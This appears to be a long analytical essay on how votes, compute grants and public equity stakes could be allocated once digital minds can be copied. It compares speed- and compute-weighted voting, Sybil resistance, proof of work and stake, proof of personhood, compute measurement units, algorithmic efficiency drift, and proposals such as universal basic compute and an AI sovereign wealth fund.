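Officials could discount each vote by how much the voter resembles others, instead of using a single test. In one simple version, similarity runs from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for exact copies. Each voter's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all voters, including itself. The table shows the result for a hundred copies that have nothing in common with anyone else.

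| Similarity between any two copies | Weight of each copy | Votes of all 100 together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 9.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 |

Exact copies have the same voting weight as under a lineage share, and copies that have led different lives get more. But a party can create differences on purpose by randomly changing its copies' tastes and memories while leaving their political aims intact. People who had never copied themselves would also lose voting weight for resembling their neighbours.

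A party could also use the discount against an opponent by creating 99 minds that resembled the opponent in almost everything except politics. The hundred minds would share about one vote, leaving the opponent with about a hundredth of a vote. Lineage shares prevent this because the lookalikes do not descend from the opponent and so have no claim on the opponent's vote.

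## Votes weighted by computing power or stake

Lineage shares require a register of who descends from whom. Officials could do without one if they allocated votes according to what each party holds at the time of an election, such as running minds, computing hardware or digital coins. Blockchains have worked this way since 2009, so there is evidence about who ends up with the votes.

### Votes by running speed

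In *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a society of emulated minds ("ems"), the economist Robin Hanson concludes that giving each em one vote works badly. Weighting votes by each em's running speed seems feasible to him, but would require intrusive monitoring.

An em can run faster or slower than a human brain. The cost of running it is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from at least a millionth to a million times human speed. An owner can therefore use the same hardware for a few fast minds or many slow ones.

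| What the same hardware runs | Votes by headcount | Votes by speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mind at 1,000 times human speed | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 minds at human speed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 minds at a thousandth of human speed | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

An owner of hardware can gain votes under a headcount rule by running more minds at slower speeds. If votes are weighted by speed instead, an owner whose hardware can run one mind at 1,000 times human speed has 1,000 votes, however it divides the hardware among minds. Weighting votes by speed is therefore almost the same as weighting them by hardware. It would leave biological humans with little influence, since Hanson expects a typical em (an emulated human mind) to run about a thousand times as fast as a human, which would give it a thousand votes to the human's one.

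Votes weighted by speed stop matching hardware near the limits of speed. Extra processors speed up a mind only while its work can be split into parts that run in parallel. After that, the owner needs faster components, which may cost much more. Suppose that doubling a mind's speed from one million to two million times human speed takes four times the hardware. The owner would again gain votes by making copies, since the same hardware could run four minds at the lower speed, for a total of four million votes instead of two million.

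At very low speeds, storing a mind costs more than running it. If storage costs as much as running the mind at a millionth of human speed, a mind at that speed costs twice as much as the computing power counted in its vote. Its owner would get more votes for the same money by running fewer minds faster.

Speed weighting also relies on all minds needing about the same amount of hardware to run at a given speed. That is plausible for ems, which all emulate human brains. A designed mind might need far less hardware, which would give its owner more votes per machine.

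Monitoring has to be intrusive because ems can change speed temporarily. An em that ran at a thousand times human speed on polling day, and at human speed for the rest of a four-year term, would have 1,000 votes if officials measured only that day, but about 1.7 if they averaged its speed over the whole term. To calculate that average, officials would need continuous access to the hardware, and would have to check that it was running a mind and not filler software. Most of Hanson's ems fear that someone will steal a copy of them to torture or enslave it, so they would have reason to keep inspectors out.

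### How a headcount drifts towards compute

If minds can be copied freely, giving each mind one vote leads to much the same distribution of votes as weighting votes by compute. A party with compute C can run C/c voters if each mind needs an amount c. Suppose party A has 600 units of compute, party B has 400, and each mind needs 10. A can run 60 voters and B can run 40, so their shares of the vote equal their shares of compute.

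B can increase its share of the vote by building minds that need fewer units. At 5 units each, B has 80 votes against A's 60, or 57 per cent. Once A adopts the same design, it has 120 votes against 80 and is back at 60 per cent. The population has then doubled and each mind is smaller, but both parties have the same shares as before.

It continues until both parties run the mind that needs the least compute among those the law accepts as voters. If the law tests for a particular capacity, designers have reason to build minds with that capacity and little else. They can also run each voter more slowly, since a mind run at a thousandth of the speed needs about a thousandth of the compute. A headcount rule would therefore need a minimum speed as well as a test of personhood.

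Weighting votes by compute would give A the same 60 per cent even if it ran no voters, so it could use all 600 units for other work. Under the headcount rule, a party's votes depend only on the compute it uses to run voters, which favours whoever cares most about winning. A human without compute would have no vote under the compute rule. The headcount rule gives them one, but it counts for little among 200 votes and almost nothing among 200 million.

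Goldstein and Salib suggest that the law might require AI reproduction to involve random ideological variation. If 60 of every 100 new minds vote with their maker and 40 vote against, the maker gains a net 20 votes, so each net vote takes five times as much compute as before. People with more compute could still gain more votes unless the new minds divide evenly. Goldstein and Salib also consider excluding AIs designed to obey a particular human, because their votes would duplicate that human's. Officials would then have to distinguish AIs that obey a person from AIs that simply agree with that person.

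### Sybil attacks

Identities that are easy to create were a problem in computer networks long before digital minds. Many networks protect a file by storing it on several computers, which fails if one machine is posing as all of them. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) named this kind of deception and showed that it is hard to prevent without a central authority that certifies identities.

A network without such an authority can ask each participant to prove that it has resources, for example by solving a puzzle within a time limit. Douceur shows that an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest participant the network admits can still present 50 identities. The number of identities is again the ratio C/c, where c is the minimum a participant needs to pass. Lowering this minimum admits more participants with few resources, but it also lets attackers with many resources present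 more identities.

Even this bound holds only if the network tests everyone at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can pass the test under one name, free its machines and pass again under another, as often as it likes. A census of digital minds would have the same weakness. If inspectors visited one data centre on Monday and another on Tuesday, a party could move its compute between them and have it counted twice. If inspectors returned to the same data centre each day, the party could run different minds on the same machines for each visit.

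Letting accepted members vouch for new ones does not help. If a new member needs three others to vouch for it, an attacker with the resources of four minimal participants can create three identities and use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concludes that large networks cannot realistically meet the conditions for safety, which include nearly equal resources for all participants.

### Proof of work

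In *Bitcoin*, the currency's pseudonymous designer, Satoshi Nakamoto (2008), tied votes to calculation rather than identity, describing the result as "essentially one-CPU-one-vote" (a CPU is a computer's central processing unit). The network had to agree on the order of payments so that nobody could spend the same coin twice. One vote per internet address would have favoured anyone who could obtain many addresses. Nakamoto's method, *proof of work*, has five steps.

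1. Users broadcast their payments, and each miner gathers new ones into a block.
2. The miner adds an arbitrary number to the block and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any data into a string of bits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation.
3. If the string starts with enough zeros, the miner broadcasts the block. If not, the miner tries another number. Each extra zero required doubles the average number of attempts, but anyone can check a success with one calculation.
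4. Other miners check that the payments are valid and the coins unspent. They accept the block by building the next one on top of it.
5. If rival chains of blocks appear, miners follow the one that contains the most work.

Each attempt is equally likely to succeed, so a miner's chance of winning a block is proportional to its computing power. When miners add hardware, the network makes the puzzle harder to keep the rate of new blocks steady. A miner's chance of winning therefore depends only on its share of the total computing power.

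Security depends on how computing power is divided. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with 10 per cent of the power has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of reversing a payment once five more blocks have been added after the one containing it. With 30 per cent of the power, the chance is about 18 per cent, and an attacker with a majority eventually succeeds.

Allocating votes among digital minds by proof of work would divert compute from running minds. To prove that it has compute, a party must use some of it to solve puzzles, and that compute cannot run minds at the same time.

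### Proof of stake and votes by token

*Proof of stake* replaces calculation with a deposit of coins. On Ethereum, a large blockchain that uses this method, holders take part by depositing coins and running software called a validator. Validators check each new block and attest that it is valid, and each attestation is weighted in proportion to the deposit behind it. According to the project's guide *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, payments become final when validators with 66 per cent of all deposited coins agree on two successive checkpoints.

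When a validator breaks the rules, the network can destroy part of its deposit and expel it. The network destroys a larger part when many validators break the rules together. Bitcoin has no comparable penalty because it cannot destroy a miner's machines.

Other groups use tokens to vote on policy. A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, runs on rules written into blockchain software, and its members commonly have one vote per token on matters such as fees and spending. DAOs can reliably count tokens but not people because, as Keidar, Lewis-Pye and colleagues point out in *Constitutional Consensus for Democratic Governance* (2025), these organisations can verify participants' resources but have no trusted identities.

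### Who holds the votes

Most Bitcoin miners work through pools, which combine their efforts and share the rewards. Each block has a single winner, so cautious miners have an incentive to merge. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, by b10c, reports that the two largest pools, Foundry and AntPool, had 49 per cent of the network's computing power. Later figures from Hashrate Index, a data service, show them with 47.6 per cent in 2026 and F2Pool with 16.4 per cent, for a total of 64 per cent.

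A pool does not own all the machines that work for it, and miners can leave a pool they distrust. But ownership of the machines has also been concentrated. The economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar found that about 50 miners, 0.1 per cent of the total, controlled half of all capacity, according to Fortune (2021).

The coins were less concentrated than the machines. The same study found that the thousand largest individual investors held about 3 million bitcoins, roughly a sixth of the total. That was probably an underestimate, because one owner can use many addresses. Makarov and Schoar had to treat about 20,000 addresses holding very early coins as 20,000 people, although Nakamoto may have owned them all. Even under a proportional rule, a holder may split its coins to hide how much it has.

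*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on token votes, covering 570 DAOs between July 2020 and September 2024. On average, the three largest voters cast 67.6 per cent of the votes. The median number of voters was 28. The paper also measures concentration by squaring each voter's share and adding the results. The average was 0.32, about what three equal voters would produce.

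This concentration may harm the organisations. A large holder needs few extra tokens to pass a proposal that benefits only itself, but loses money if the tokens fall in value. Han and colleagues predict that the danger is greatest at intermediate holdings, which are large enough that the holder needs few extra tokens to win but too small for it to bear most of the damage. Their data fit this pattern. A rise of one standard deviation in concentration was associated with a 3.9 percentage point drop in the weekly growth of deposited assets.

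They found a similar relationship when they used token giveaways, which spread ownership, to isolate the effect of concentrated ownership. But organisations choose when to hold giveaways, so other changes may explain part of the result.

Large holders can also leave before the damage reaches them. The original developer of SushiSwap, a trading platform, abruptly quit and sold all their tokens, and the price collapsed. Some DAOs give more votes to members who lock up their tokens for longer, and deposits in those DAOs grew faster. A lock-up rule for compute votes would stop a party from renting machines for an election and returning them the next day.

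### Protection against splitting and against purchase

Proportional weights remove the gain from splitting, but a party can still buy more of whatever carries the votes.

| Rule | Does splitting add votes? | What a party can buy to gain votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per account | Yes, almost without limit | Nothing needed |
| One vote per digital mind | Yes, until compute runs out | Hardware |
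| Votes by compute | No | Hardware |
| Votes by token | No | Tokens |
| One vote per verified human | No, if nobody can register twice | Control of other people's accounts |

The cost of a majority depends on whether the total number of votes can grow. If existing parties have 100 units of compute, an outsider can build 101 new units and outvote them all without anyone's consent. If there are 100 tokens and no one can issue more, the outsider must persuade holders to sell at least 51. Low turnout reduces this cost. If the holders of only 10 tokens vote, an outsider can win by buying 11 tokens from holders who don't vote.

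### Proof of personhood

Some computer scientists want online votes allocated by person instead of by resources. Bryan Ford argues in *Technologizing Democracy or Democratizing Technology* that proof of work and proof of stake both reward investment, so they tend to make the rich richer. Holders' relative shares would stay the same if they all earned the same rate of return and reinvested it. But miners with cheap electricity and the latest machines earn more per unit spent, and people who cannot afford to invest have no votes.

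*Proof of personhood* gives each human one credential without necessarily recording who they are. Ford's version relies on people having only one body each. Organisers hold simultaneous gatherings in many places and close the doors at a set moment. After that, people may only leave, and each receives one anonymous credential on the way out. Holding the gatherings at the same time prevents anyone from attending two and meets Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests. The credentials expire, so people must attend again to renew them.

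Borge Chavez, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues (2017), in *Proof-of-Personhood*, proposed a currency that uses such credentials instead of computing power or stake. Ford prefers physical presence to documents because passport scans sell for about 15 dollars on the black market. He also prefers it to fingerprints or iris scans because those require a vast searchable database.

The blockchain Idena tried an online version from August 2019. Every one to three weeks, participants logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles that computers could not solve at the time. Each verified person received one vote and a roughly equal reward. The puzzles kept bots out until at least May 2022, although a few unusually quick people may have managed two or three accounts.

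Other people took over many of the accounts anyway. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how "puppeteers" paid participants to solve the puzzles and hand over the secret keys to their accounts. Participants could earn 2 to 14 dollars for half an hour's work. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40 per cent of accounts and received almost half of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19 per cent of all accounts. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, so this is not an opponent's description of the project.

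Idena had solved the problem of fake identities, but real people sold control of their votes. It then moved to a mixed system in which a vote's weight rises with stake, but less than in proportion. Like square-root weights, these weights reward people for splitting their stake among several identities, so the new system still depends on checking identities.

Ford has worked on a remedy for bought and coerced votes. In a private booth, each voter receives one real credential and as many fake ones as they like. All of them appear to work, but the system counts only votes cast with the real one. Buyers cannot tell which kind a voter has sold them, so they have little reason to pay. *Democratic Voting in DAOs* (Ford, 2026) describes a user study in which 96 per cent of participants understood the idea, but only 53 per cent said they would create a fake credential in real life.

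The method works better for votes than for payments. If a credential also entitled its holder to a basic income, a buyer could tell whether it was real by seeing whether the money arrived.

These gatherings depend on the fact that, as Ford notes, "expendable clones are still science fiction", and digital minds would undermine that assumption. Two copies of a mind in robot bodies could attend gatherings in different cities at the same moment. If copies count as persons, both would be entitled to a credential and neither would have cheated. A party's votes would then depend on how many bodies it could afford. Organisers could admit only biological humans, but that would exclude every digital mind, including those that had never made a copy.

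Fake credentials also would not weaken a party's control over its copies. They protect a voter who secretly disagrees with the vote buyer, but a loyal copy would use its real credential to vote as its maker wished without being bribed or threatened.

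## Measuring compute when a unit keeps doing more

Allocating votes by compute requires a unit that officials can measure, though it doesn't require a register of persons. A constitution or contract could base votes on operations, installed chips, hours of use, energy, tokens, money or a percentage of the total. The choice affects who holds the votes today. It also affects what a holding is worth later, because better chips and software let the same unit do more each year.

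### Seven possible units

| Unit | What officials would measure | Who could check it | How a party could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | Calculations completed over a period | An auditor with access to the machines | Switch to less precise arithmetic, or run pointless calculations |
| Installed capacity | Rated speed of all chips | Chip makers, customs officers, inspectors on site | Buy chips and leave them idle |
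| Chip-hours | Hours for which chips run | Cloud companies, from billing records | Run the cheapest chip that counts |
| Energy | Electricity a data centre uses | The electricity company | Keep inefficient chips, or waste power |
| Tokens | Pieces of text that models read and write | Usually only the company running the model | Cut text into smaller pieces, or supply a weaker model |
| Money | Market value of hardware or services | Accountants and tax officials | Trade with a related firm at artificial prices |
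| Percentage of the total | One party's compute and everyone else's | A body that can inspect every large holder | Overstate one's own compute, or hide compute from the total |

A chip performs more operations per second, but less accurately, if it stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16. On older chips this roughly doubles the speed, but Vladimir Nesov, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), puts the factor at 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips. If a law counted operations without fixing their precision, the owner of such chips could more than quadruple its votes by switching from 16 bits to 8.

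Installed capacity is easier to check, because makers publish each chip's rated speed and an inspector only has to count the chips. The research organisation Epoch AI converts all AI chips into multiples of one Nvidia model, the H100. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s.

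Chips in use seldom reach their rated speed. A chip running a language model has to keep fetching the model's parameters from memory, and may spend more time waiting for data than calculating. For this reason, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data, when it estimates how much compute AI research agents need. If votes were allocated by rated speed, a party could buy chips with fast arithmetic and slow memory and get many votes per dollar, even though those chips could run few minds.

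Counting only the operations that chips perform would exclude idle machines, but owners would then run filler work to keep their votes, which would be wasteful in much the same way as proof of work. Chip-hours are also difficult to use because a contract must name a chip. Nvidia's Blackwell generation has already largely replaced the H100 and its successor, so a promise of H100-hours may soon refer to a chip that Nvidia no longer makes.

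Compute can be measured by the energy it uses, which electricity companies already meter for billing. OpenAI has reported its compute in terms of power, at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later. But if votes were allocated this way, a party whose old chips need twice the power for the same work would get twice the votes.

Tokens are the least reliable measure. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives this as one reason why scores for text prediction are hard to compare. A company that owed someone a million tokens could deliver less text by adopting a system that cuts the same text into more pieces. The number of tokens is also a poor measure of the work done. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's Sarah Friar describes changes to the software around one model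 that raised its score on a set of reasoning puzzles from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it used a sixth as many output tokens.

Whatever unit it uses, the law must also decide whether a chip's votes belong to its owner or its user. OpenAI, for example, rents its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *hyperscalers control most compute*. If owners held the votes, those five companies could together pass any measure that needed a two-thirds majority. If users held them, many of the votes would go to the companies that rent the chips. A chip would be counted twice if its owner and its user could both register it.

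### Checking a party's figures from outside

Outsiders have found it hard to estimate even the compute behind well-known products. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was far below what outsiders had assumed. After the disclosure, Nesov cut an earlier guess about one group of Claude models from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, and had to revise several other guesses as well, including the precision of the arithmetic and how fully the chips were used.

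Giving inspectors access would help, but voters might still have to take the result on trust. The evaluation group METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how it allocates compute and have outside evaluators, working inside the company, check the figures. An election that depended on such figures would need evaluators whom the losing side also trusted.

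Owners have reason to overstate their compute if it brings them votes, and to hide it if they must hand over part of it or pay tax on it. Using a single register for both purposes would set these incentives against each other, but they would not necessarily cancel out.

### Efficiency drift

*Efficiency drift* is the change over time in what one unit of compute can do, as hardware and algorithms improve. Hardware matters if the unit is a chip-hour or a kilowatt-hour, since newer chips do more calculations in an hour or with the same power. If the unit is an operation of fixed precision, only algorithms matter. For that case the formula is:

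effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new algorithm needs half as many operations for the same result, 1,000 units of physical compute do the work that once took 2,000.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast algorithms improve. They combined 1,324 test results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows, where log is the natural logarithm:

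C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of models and got an average of 0.168. Within each family, the developer had used the same training recipe with different amounts of compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

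The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates across the three families range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement. The central estimate rose to ninefold when Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds gains of about 1.6 times a year when data and model size are held fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates three times a year from the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute later developers need to match a level others have already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*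 (2026) cites gains of two to six times a year.

These differences become very large within a few years. The last column shows how many units it would take three years from now to fulfill a contract for the amount of work that 1,000 units can do today.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over three years | Units owed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 4.1× | 244 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 27× | 37 |
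| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 216× | 4.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9× | 729× | 1.4 |
| MIRI, low | 16× | 4,096× | 0.24 |
| MIRI, high | 60× | 216,000× | 0.005 |

No court could enforce a contract on those terms unless it also named the method of estimation.

There may be no single figure for how much more a unit of compute can do, because the gain can depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares current methods with an older type of neural network. Current methods were about 8 times as efficient at a very small scale, about 10¹⁵ operations, and an estimated 3,360 or so times as efficient at the scale of 2023's large models. The larger gain is mostly because the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, grows with scale. If this pattern continues, a party with a thousand times as much compute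 as its neighbour can do more than a thousand times as much with it, so votes in proportion to physical compute would understate the difference in what the two can do.

### A grant after three years

A fixed holding's share of physical compute shrinks because other parties build more, not because each unit does more. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a fixed holding's share falls to a thirty-sixth of its original size in three years. *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the growth rate, which puts the remaining share between a twentieth and a sixty-ninth of the original.

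Suppose the world has 100,000 units of compute and a party receives a grant worth 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent. The table assumes that algorithms become six times as efficient each year and that the gain applies equally to running models. For the grant of money, it also assumes that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, the long-run rate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

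| Form of the grant | Physical units after three years | Share of the world total | Work it can do (1,000 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed 1,000 units | 1,000 | 0.028% | 216,000 |
| A fixed sum of money | 3,375 | 0.094% | 729,000 |
| A fixed number of tokens of the same quality | 4.6 | 0.00013% | 1,000 |
| 1% of the total | 35,937 | 1% | 7.8 million |

The holder of the fixed 1,000 units can do 216 times as much as before, but its share has fallen by 97 per cent. The holder is much better off if the grant was meant to provide medical advice or schooling, but has lost nearly all its voting power if the grant carried votes.

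The token grant does worst because all the gains in efficiency go to the supplier, which can produce the same tokens with less compute. This can happen quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent, to $1.20 per million output tokens, and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent, to $12. A promise of 100 million Luna output tokens a month was worth $600 before the cut and $120 after it. A person promised $600 a month instead could now buy 500 million tokens.

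Prices are a poor guide to efficiency because the seller sets them. OpenAI reports that its engineers, with help from one of its models, cut the cost of serving models by 20 per cent and raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 per cent. Those gains alone would not explain an 80 per cent price cut, which may also reflect other savings, competition or a lower profit margin.

### More minds on the same share

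Drift also changes how much influence each mind has, because the same compute can support more minds. Suppose a mind needs 10 units at the start. The party with 1,000 units can run 100 minds, and if votes follow compute, each mind has a hundredth of the party's 1 per cent. Three years later, a mind of the same ability needs about 0.046 units. If the party still has 1 per cent of the total, it can run about 776,000 minds, each with roughly 1/7,800 of the influence a mind had at the start.

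A party that kept a fixed 1,000 units could run only 21,600 minds, but they would share 0.028 per cent of the vote, so each mind would have the same influence. If the world used all its compute to run minds, each mind's influence would be the compute it needed divided by the total, and would shrink as the total grew and minds needed less compute.

A party can avoid this by not making more minds. If it keeps its 1 per cent and runs only the original 100 minds, each has as much influence as before, and the party can use the spare compute to run them faster. A human who holds a share alone is in the same position. But if some of the party's members make copies anyway, the others get a smaller part of its vote, as in a lineage that divides its vote equally.

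Older minds may be unable to use the new algorithms. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition could push wages below what humans and obsolete digital minds need to survive. A mind that still needs 10 units would be safe with a fixed grant of 10. If the state instead reduced the grant to keep effective compute constant as algorithms improved, the mind would receive 0.046 units and could not run at full speed. The case for a fixed physical quantity is therefore strongest when the grant has to keep a particular mind alive.

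### Indexation

A constitution could raise each holding in line with a published index, as many pensions rise with consumer prices. The holding's share of total compute would then depend on which index was used. An index of total computing capacity would raise the grant of 1,000 units to 35,937 after three years and keep it at 1 per cent of the total. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, an index of training compute would raise the grant to 125,000 units over the same period, or 3.5 per cent of the total.

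Lawmakers could avoid relying on a statistician by writing the yearly increase into the law, but they would then depend on a forecast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year. A grant that followed this schedule would reach about 11,400 units in three years. If the total grew 3.3-fold a year instead, the grant's share of it would fall from 1 per cent to 0.32 per cent over the same period.

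An index of efficiency would give even more power to whoever calculated it. The leading candidates rely on benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty about doubles its weight in their method. So the index is not split-proof either, and a party that wrote benchmarks could change the results. Methods also change. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of calculating Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which grew out of Ho and colleagues' approach. Such changes are routine for a research index, but if votes depended on the index, one could move votes from one party to another.

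The people who compile the index may also have ties to large holders of compute. Google DeepMind paid for the study by Ho and colleagues, and two of the study's five authors work there. These ties are no reason to doubt the result, and the team has published its code, but a constitution would still need rules about who may fund and appoint the compilers.

Different measures of progress can give very different results. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it for particular tasks. Faisal reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which had almost identical losses although their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 127 to 149. By contrast, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than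 in 2022–2025, without a matching acceleration in capabilities.

Votes could follow effective compute, but each party would then have to reveal how efficient its algorithms were. If two parties had 100 units each and one party's algorithms were twice as efficient, that party would hold two thirds of the vote. It would lose that lead once its rival copied the algorithms.

### Revaluation, baskets and percentage shares

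A legislature could revise the unit every few years, as the IMF's members do with their quotas, instead of tying it to an automatic index. AI regulation offers a small example of such a revision. Anthropic had supported a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as a starting point for regulating AI models in California. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ because the higher figure misses some capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a tenfold correction offsets only about 15 months of progress.

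Revaluation lets the people who decide account for new kinds of hardware, but it also lets them delay. If total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a fixed quantity falls to about 1/390 of its former share in five years. By then, the parties that have built the most hardware also have the most votes on whether to revalue.

A *basket* averages a party's shares of several resources. Suppose a party has 20 per cent of the world's operations per second, 10 per cent of its memory bandwidth and 6 per cent of the electricity that AI chips use. With equal weights, it has 12 per cent of the vote. If it then doubles its operations with chips that add neither bandwidth nor power use, its share of operations rises to 33 per cent, but its vote rises only to about 16 per cent. A basket therefore weakens the incentive to buy chips that do well on a single measure. A party still cannot gain votes by splitting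 into several parties, but whoever sets the weights can favour one party, for instance by giving more weight to electricity when that party has cheap power and old chips.

Allocating votes by percentage share requires no estimate of efficiency. If a constitution permanently gives a party 1 per cent of the votes, officials never have to measure compute again, though the votes will gradually stop reflecting who holds compute. If the law instead gives each party votes in proportion to its current holding, officials need a new count before every election. Epoch AI warns that its ownership data do not cover all the world's chips.

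A promise of 1 per cent of the compute itself is much more expensive to keep. In the example, someone must supply the party with 2,300 new units in the first year and about 25,000 in the third. Unless the party can pay for them, those who build the hardware bear the cost, which gives them a reason to hide what they build. If they hid a fifth of the world's compute, the party would receive only 0.8 per cent of the true total. Whoever counts the total would control the grant, and would need the power to inspect every large data centre, including those in other countries.

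## Grants of compute and equity, and who provides for a new mind

A state could share the proceeds of AI by paying everyone a basic income, but if minds were easy to copy, the copies would soon exhaust the money. It could instead give people some of the assets that produce the income, such as compute or shares in AI companies. Technology executives and politicians have proposed several versions of this since 2024, with human recipients in mind. Whether such a scheme would still work if minds were copied depends on when it counts the people it pays.

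### Universal basic compute

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, funded a trial of cash payments before he came to doubt them. Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that the trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and spent more on health care and education, but an early rise in well-being had faded by the second year.

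On a podcast in May 2024, Altman suggested an alternative he called universal basic compute. He wondered whether everyone might get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", meaning the capacity behind a future OpenAI model. In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he adds that people could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. His February 2025 blog post *Three Observations* proposed a "compute budget" to widen access to AI, as Tech Edition's *OpenAI CEO proposes 'compute budget' to widen AI access* reports. By April 2026 he believed in basic income less than he once had, and favoured "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

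Weeks objects that nobody can pay rent with compute. People can spend cash on anything, including a campaign against the companies whose taxes paid for it, whereas a compute grant ties them to infrastructure that those companies own. Letting people sell their compute would address the first objection, but they would then depend on its market price, which is hard to predict because of changes in efficiency. The rent objection hardly applies to a digital mind, which needs hardware as humans need food and housing, and could run on the grant directly instead of having to sell it first.

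### Public stakes in AI companies

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund through which all citizens would share in the economic gains from AI. Altman later suggested that each leading American AI company contribute 5 per cent of its equity, but Tom's Hardware reported that none of the companies besides OpenAI had indicated it would take part. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (July 2026) described OpenAI's talks with the administration as very preliminary.

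Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take a much larger stake. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax companies whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. The companies would pay in newly issued shares until the government held half of their equity, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. A public fund would hold the shares, and Congress could spend 5 per cent of their average market value each year on direct payments, health care, education and housing.

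In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that the fund would pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. But the fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. Since other shareholders would own the other half of the companies, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders acknowledged many of them are not yet profitable.

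The bill guards against two ways of escaping the tax. A firm with $600 million in receipts might split into four firms with $150 million each, all below the threshold, so the bill treats companies under common control as one. A company might also shrink the public fund's stake by issuing more shares to other people, so it would then owe the fund enough new shares to keep that stake at half.

No similar rule protects a person's part of the fund. If the number of recipients doubled, each would receive half as much. The president, with the Senate's consent, would appoint seven commissioners to cast the fund's votes in the companies. If copies could vote in national elections, whoever made the most copies could gain control of the commission as well as a larger part of the payments.

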